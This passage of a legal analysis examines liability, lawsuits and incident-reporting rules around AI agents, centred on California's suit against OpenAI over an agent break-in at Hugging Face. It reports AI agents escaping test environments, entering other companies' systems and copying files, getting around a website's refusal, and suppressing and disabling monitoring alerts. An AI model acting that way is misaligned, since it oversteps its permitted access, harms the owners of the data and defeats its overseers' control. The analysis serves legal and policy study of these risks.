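California's law AB 316 applies to civil cases against anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm. These defendants may not argue that the system acted autonomously. Common Dreams' *If AI Commits a Crime, We Already Know Who to Charge*, an opinion article in favour of prosecuting AI companies, acknowledges that the law doesn't make them automatically liable. They may still dispute that they caused the harm, that anyone could have foreseen it, or that the fault was theirs alone.

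In the case of the leaked price, AB 316 would remove much of the manufacturer's remaining defence against Supplier A. The manufacturer knew that A had quoted the price in confidence, and in a California court it could no longer argue that the assistant had disclosed it on its own.

The law would give less help to the competitor whose price list the assistant downloaded. To win damages under the federal trade secret law, the competitor has to prove that the manufacturer knew, or had reason to know, how the list was obtained. AB 316 takes away a defence, but the competitor must still prove its case. A manufacturer whose staff never saw the list and had no reason to suspect it existed could say so without blaming the machine.

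## Liability claims, AI statutes and duties to report

Nobody has yet shown that anyone at an AI developer intended an agent to break into another company, so the first plaintiffs have chosen laws that don't require proof of such intent. California's attorney general, a non-profit law group and the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) all rely on general bans on unfair or deceptive business practices. Legislators have written newer rules on products that change after sale and on incidents that developers must report. They wrote most of these rules to prevent injuries, disasters and privacy breaches, so they protect trade secrets only incidentally.

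### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 California sued OpenAI over the July break-in at Hugging Face. Attorney General Rob Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* makes two claims against the OpenAI Foundation, OpenAI Group PBC and up to 100 defendants whom the state may name later. One is under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The other is public nuisance, meaning conduct that harms a community or a considerable number of people.

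Bonta argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable". He alleges that OpenAI removed safeguards from its experimental models, tested them in a poorly secured environment, and ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. OpenAI's account of the weeks before the attack supports some of these allegations. Bonta also alleges deception, because OpenAI had assured the public that it ran such tests under strict control and constant oversight.

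The nuisance claim is the bolder of the two. In 2017 a California appeals court upheld most of a judgment against three companies over lead paint in houses, because they had promoted it for indoor use while knowing it was dangerous. Bonta has to persuade a court that badly contained testing is a comparable hazard. The lead paint was still on the walls, but most of the harm he warns about, such as attacks on hospitals and power grids, hasn't happened.

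OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*. Bonta has called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents", but IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* notes that these are losses of control that the company reported, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. The total doesn't show how many exposed anyone's data. SGGP's *Bang California kiện OpenAI vì vi phạm an ninh mạng*, a Vietnamese report citing NBC News, adds that OpenAI had made only 27 of the incidents public, which would leave more than 50 that outsiders can't examine.

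In Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replies that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. He also lists what the company has done since July, including publishing technical and independent reports and strengthening its safeguards. His objection to the choice of defendant is reasonable but a weak defence, because OpenAI could also foresee a risk that every major laboratory had identified. The steps taken since July may matter more when a judge decides whether a court order is still needed.

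The state wants an order changing OpenAI's practices, the return of any money or property it acquired through unfair competition, the profits from the alleged misconduct, and penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two named defendants, the penalties would total $400,000 (80 × 2 × $2,500), a small sum for OpenAI. If it instead counted a violation for each person who read a misleading statement, the total could be very large.

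NPR writes that California also wants damages, but the complaint's title lists only an injunction, abatement of the nuisance, penalties and other equitable relief. A company whose files an agent copied would therefore get no compensation for its lost secrets. No court had ruled on either claim when IBTimes UK reported the filing.

### The non-profits' suits

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a non-profit law group, had already sued OpenAI in the same court on 29 September. LASST wants an order barring OpenAI's agents from entering other people's systems without permission, according to ABC News' *OpenAI sued by safety group over autonomous hack of Hugging Face*. Its central argument is that OpenAI knew its agents were out of control and failed to restrain them, according to Atkins (2026) in *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*. OpenAI called the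 suit "completely without merit".

A private plaintiff under the Unfair Competition Law must have lost money or property, and LASST was not hacked. The group says it had to divert resources to explaining the break-in to regulators and the public. That argument has some support in a 2023 decision, in which California's Supreme Court held that a doctors' association could sue an insurer because the association's staff had spent time countering a policy that threatened its mission. But the court excluded the cost of preparing the lawsuit, so LASST has to show that it did extra work beyond suing. The attorney general can sue without showing that the state lost anything.

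Hugging Face, the obvious plaintiff, is not a party to LASST's suit. Infobae's *Una ONG demandó a OpenAI* (2026) reports that OpenAI tried to invest $100 million in Hugging Face after the attack, that the talks failed, and that Nvidia then agreed to buy Hugging Face. Unless one of the victims sues, the courts won't have to decide what a copied code repository is worth, or whether copying it was misappropriation.

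On 12 November a group of non-profits made a much broader request, asking the San Francisco court to stop OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division from further developing their most advanced models, also on grounds of unfair competition and nuisance. Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division* also reports that in September Florida asked a judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight, and that the request was still pending. LASST's narrower request would be more useful to a company with files to protect, because a court could grant it without deciding whether AI threatens humanity.

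### The FTC and "rogue" agents

The FTC has confirmed that it is investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers (Associated Press, *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers*, 2026). According to an unnamed source in The Indian Express' *US FTC investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over potential consumer harms*, the agency took its first steps before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, and will examine whether the companies broke federal bans on unfair and deceptive practices.

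The National Law Review's *Rogue AI Agents Probed* explains how those bans could apply. A developer might act unfairly by failing to contain an agent capable of foreseeable harm, or deceptively by overstating how well its safeguards work. The unfairness theory may embarrass the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson. Zweifel-Keegan notes in *A view from DC* that Ferguson dissented two years ago when the FTC penalised Rytr, whose AI writing tool could produce fake reviews. Ferguson argued that unfairness requires proof of substantial injury that people couldn't avoid. An owner that doesn't know an agent has entered its system can hardly avoid the injury, but the FTC would still have to show that reading the files caused substantial injury.

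In September Ferguson said he would resist describing agents as actors that "break loose" with "wills and desires of their own". The Straits Times' *US trade commission chair suggests AI developers should be liable* reports his claim that reviews of audit trails had shown the systems following the instructions they received. This claim is too strong for some of the known cases, such as the research task in which a model got around a government website's refusal.

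But Ferguson's legal conclusion doesn't depend on that claim, because a company can be responsible for a tool that malfunctions. According to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Flags 'Significant & Unpredictable' Legal Risk From Autonomous AI Agents*, he conceded that new questions arise when a tool behaves unexpectedly, and asked whether an innocent user should answer for the result. Calling an agent a tool doesn't settle that question, because the judges in the Perplexity case also called the Assistant a tool and concluded that the user, not the developer, had accessed Amazon's computers.

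### Anthropic's warning to investors

According to the Free Press Journal, Anthropic has warned prospective investors that customers and users may bring claims over what its agents do, and that the limits on liability in its contracts may not be "enforceable or adequate". Anthropic also says it is unsettled whether an agent's actions count as a product, a service or something else, and when they legally bind the organisation that deployed the agent.

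Companies about to sell shares list every risk they can think of, partly so that investors can't later accuse them of hiding one. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* quotes an expert on share offerings who makes a similar point. The warning is therefore poor evidence of how likely such claims are, but it raises real legal questions. If the purchasing assistant accepts Supplier B's offer in an email, the manufacturer may or may not have a contract. A person injured by an agent usually has to prove carelessness if the agent is a service, but may not have to if it is a product.

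### Products that keep learning

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive counts software, including AI systems, as a product. It applies to products that reach the market or enter service after 9 December 2026. An injured person has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but not that the manufacturer was careless. When judges decide whether a product was defective, they must consider how any ability to keep learning after sale affects its safety. According to the directive's preamble, a manufacturer who designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm this causes.

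Manufacturers can normally defend themselves by showing that the defect probably didn't exist when they sold the product. The directive removes this defence if the defect comes from a software update, a missing security update or a substantial modification under the manufacturer's control. For example, if the manufacturer of a home assistant replaces its model in March and the new version deletes a family's photographs in April, it can't defend itself by proving that the old version worked properly. If another company substantially modifies the product outside the manufacturer's control and then sells it or puts it into service, that company takes on the manufacturer's liability.

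The vendor may still argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, unless national law excludes this defence. Published incidents make that argument harder to make.

The directive offers almost no protection for confidential information. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, damage to property, or the destruction or corruption of data not used for work. The preamble says that economic loss or an invasion of privacy isn't enough by itself. A manufacturer whose price file leaks therefore cannot claim under the directive. Nor can an employee whose bank details leak, unless the leak causes harm the directive covers, such as a medically recognised psychological illness.

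### Substantial modification under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act sets duties for companies in advance and leaves compensation mostly to other laws. Its definition of an AI system allows for "adaptiveness after deployment". The Act is strictest about high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Providers must assess these systems before sale, protect them against attacks that alter their behaviour or extract confidential data, and monitor them after sale. If a system keeps learning, the provider must also reduce the risk that biased outputs feed back into its training.

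A high-risk system needs a new assessment after a substantial modification. This is a change that the provider did not plan in the original assessment and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. An operator who makes a substantial modification becomes the provider and takes over the provider's duties.

This works well when somebody changes the system. It is less clear who is responsible when an agent's behaviour shifts because its stored memory has filled up with a user's habits, since nobody decided to change anything. The provider may catch the shift through its duty to monitor the system, but lawyers could dispute whether it was a modification. The high-risk duties don't apply yet, and they wouldn't cover the purchasing assistant, because the Act doesn't list this kind of purchasing as a high-risk use.

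The developer of the assistant's underlying model has separate duties. It must test the most capable models, reduce their serious risks and protect them against theft and attack. The Act presumes that this group includes any model that took more than 10²⁵ computing operations to train. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model counts as a new provider only if the modification takes more than about a third of the computation used to train the original. A customer could therefore use 3 × 10²⁴ operations to fine-tune a model trained with 10²⁵ without taking on any of these duties.

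That threshold is based on the assumption that a small amount of training makes a small difference, which the experiments with insecure code contradict. A manufacturer that caused wider misbehaviour by fine-tuning its assistant on old email would fall far below the threshold. The original developer would have no reason to test a version it had never seen.

### Approval for planned changes

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a more practical way of handling updates. A manufacturer that significantly changes an approved medical device normally needs the FDA's permission again, which would be slow for software that improves every few months. Since December 2022, the FDA has been able to approve a predetermined change control plan along with the device. The plan describes the changes the manufacturer intends to make, how it will carry out and test each one, and their benefits and risks.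 Once the plan is approved, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again.

Suppose a company sells software that looks for fractures in X-rays. Its plan might allow the company to release versions retrained on images from new scanners if they still find at least 95% of the fractures in a fixed test set. The plan wouldn't authorise an update that finds only 93%, or one that also looks for tumours.

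The manufacturer is clearly responsible for the changes it makes, but the plan covers only changes that somebody anticipated. Software can also become less accurate without any change to its code when a hospital buys a new scanner or starts to see different patients. The manufacturer needs continuous monitoring to notice this. The FDA is concerned with whether a device is safe and effective, and has little reason to ask whether it would disclose a supplier's prices.

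A company could apply the same idea to its purchasing assistant without a regulator. Its contract could let the vendor replace the model only after the new version has passed the company's practice tasks, and require notice of any other change. The company would then know who was responsible for an untested update, but it would still have to do its own monitoring for drift.

### Would anybody have to report it?

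Suppose a developer is testing an agent, which escapes and enters a stranger's server. It reads two files, a price list and a table of employees' bank details. It damages nothing and hurts nobody. These are the main reporting rules that might apply:

| Rule | Who must report | To whom | Time limit | Price list | Bank details |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, the EU's privacy law | The company that holds the data | The privacy regulator, and the employees if the risk to them is high | 72 hours for the regulator | Not covered | Covered |
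| EU AI Act, most capable models | The developer | The EU's AI Office | Without undue delay | Doubtful | Possibly covered |
| California's SB 53 | The developer | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days | Not covered | Not covered |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | The developer | A state office | 72 hours | Not covered | Not covered |
| India's 2022 cybersecurity directions | The company that was entered, and perhaps the developer | CERT-In, the national response team | 6 hours | Covered | Covered |

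The GDPR treats unauthorised access to personal data as a breach, so it is enough that the agent read the bank details. The price of a bearing isn't personal data. The company that controls the data has the duty to report the breach, and the 72-hour limit starts when that company becomes aware of it. If the agent got in during April and the company first learned of it from the developer in July, the limit would start in July. The developer might have duties of its own if it became legally responsible for data its agent brought back, but how the GDPR applies when nobody chose to collect the data is unsettled.

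Katie Nadro, a lawyer quoted by Infobae, said around the end of September that none of the reported incidents with uncontrolled agents had led to a confirmed breach of other people's regulated data. The WorkOS intrusion in October, in which an escaped agent obtained customers' names and phone numbers, comes much closer to such a breach.

Under the EU AI Act, developers of the most capable models must report "serious incidents". These include death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights. Privacy is a fundamental right, so the loss of the bank details might qualify. The loss of the price list would qualify only if it counted as serious harm to property. A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed, also covers serious cybersecurity breaches involving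 a model, with an initial report due within five days.

The Act doesn't apply to research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. Legislators wanted to avoid burdening laboratories, and probably assumed that experiments would stay inside them. The prototype that did most of the damage at Hugging Face was never meant for release, so OpenAI could argue that the Act didn't apply to its tests. A developer's argument would be much weaker if the agent were built on a model already on sale.

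**SB 53.** California's law has applied to developers of the largest models since January 2026, but it requires a report only for four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- access to, changes to or theft of a model's weights that leads to death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident
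- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

An agent that quietly read two files would not fit any of the first three kinds of incident. The last kind is the most promising for an owner of secrets. The Associated Press reports that in early October OpenAI disclosed that some agents it used internally had suppressed monitoring alerts and disabled monitoring. Such an incident might have to be reported if it showed the higher risk, whatever the agents had read. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation under SB 53, but neither of Bonta's two claims against OpenAI is brought directly under that law. Its definitions may explain why, since the 80 losses of control apparently injured nobody.

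New York's RAISE Act gives developers less time to report than California's law does but, after amendments, defines a reportable incident in much the same way. The broader bill that the legislature passed in June 2025 counted a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user" as a safety incident if the event showed an increased risk of critical harm. That definition would have fit an escaped agent much better, although a lawyer could still have argued that reading a price list showed no such risk.

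**India's rules.** CERT-In's directions make unauthorised access to computer systems and data a reportable incident, even if the data is not personal and nobody is harmed. They are therefore the only rules of the five that clearly cover the price list. Companies, service providers and data centres must report within six hours of noticing an incident or being told about one. A foreign developer that sells services in India might also have to report what its agent did there, but CERT-In wrote the directions with the organisation under attack in mind.

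The directions also require organisations to keep their system logs for 180 days. Logs kept that long would still have included records of the April intrusion by Anthropic's model when the company gave notice in July. India's newer privacy rules, published in November 2025, give companies 18 months to prepare. The rules will then require them to notify everyone affected by a breach of personal data, however small the risk, but they don't cover trade secrets.

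None of the five rules requires the developer to tell the company whose files its agent read. Anthropic did so voluntarily in July, as did the developers whose reports led to India's October advisory. Under the European and American AI laws, a developer could report fully to a government office without telling the owner, and California exempts such reports from public records requests. Ferguson has suggested that the FTC's power to act against companies that hide data breaches might also extend to AI developers. If courts accepted that, owners would have a better chance of finding out, but the FTC hasn't yet tested the idea in a case.

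State officials are trying to get the information in other ways. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's office joined 15 states in demanding answers from OpenAI (*Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*). California subpoenaed the company before suing it. Bonta's office says it still doesn't know the scope of the problem, because OpenAI hasn't answered its detailed questions (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026).

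### The White House accord

On 29 September AI executives, including OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, signed an accord at the White House. They promised to set up safety systems against major risks such as cyberattacks and the creation of chemical weapons. The Indian Express reports that the meeting produced no movement towards new regulation, and NPR describes the agreement as nonbinding. A company that lost its price list to an AI agent from one of the signatories' companies couldn't use the accord to demand notice, an investigation or compensation.

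Voluntary promises can have legal consequences. If a developer tells the public that it has a safeguard it lacks, the FTC or a state can call the statement deceptive, as Bonta does with OpenAI's assurances about its testing. The more precise the promise, the easier it is to prove that the developer broke it. A developer may therefore follow its lawyers' advice and promise very little.
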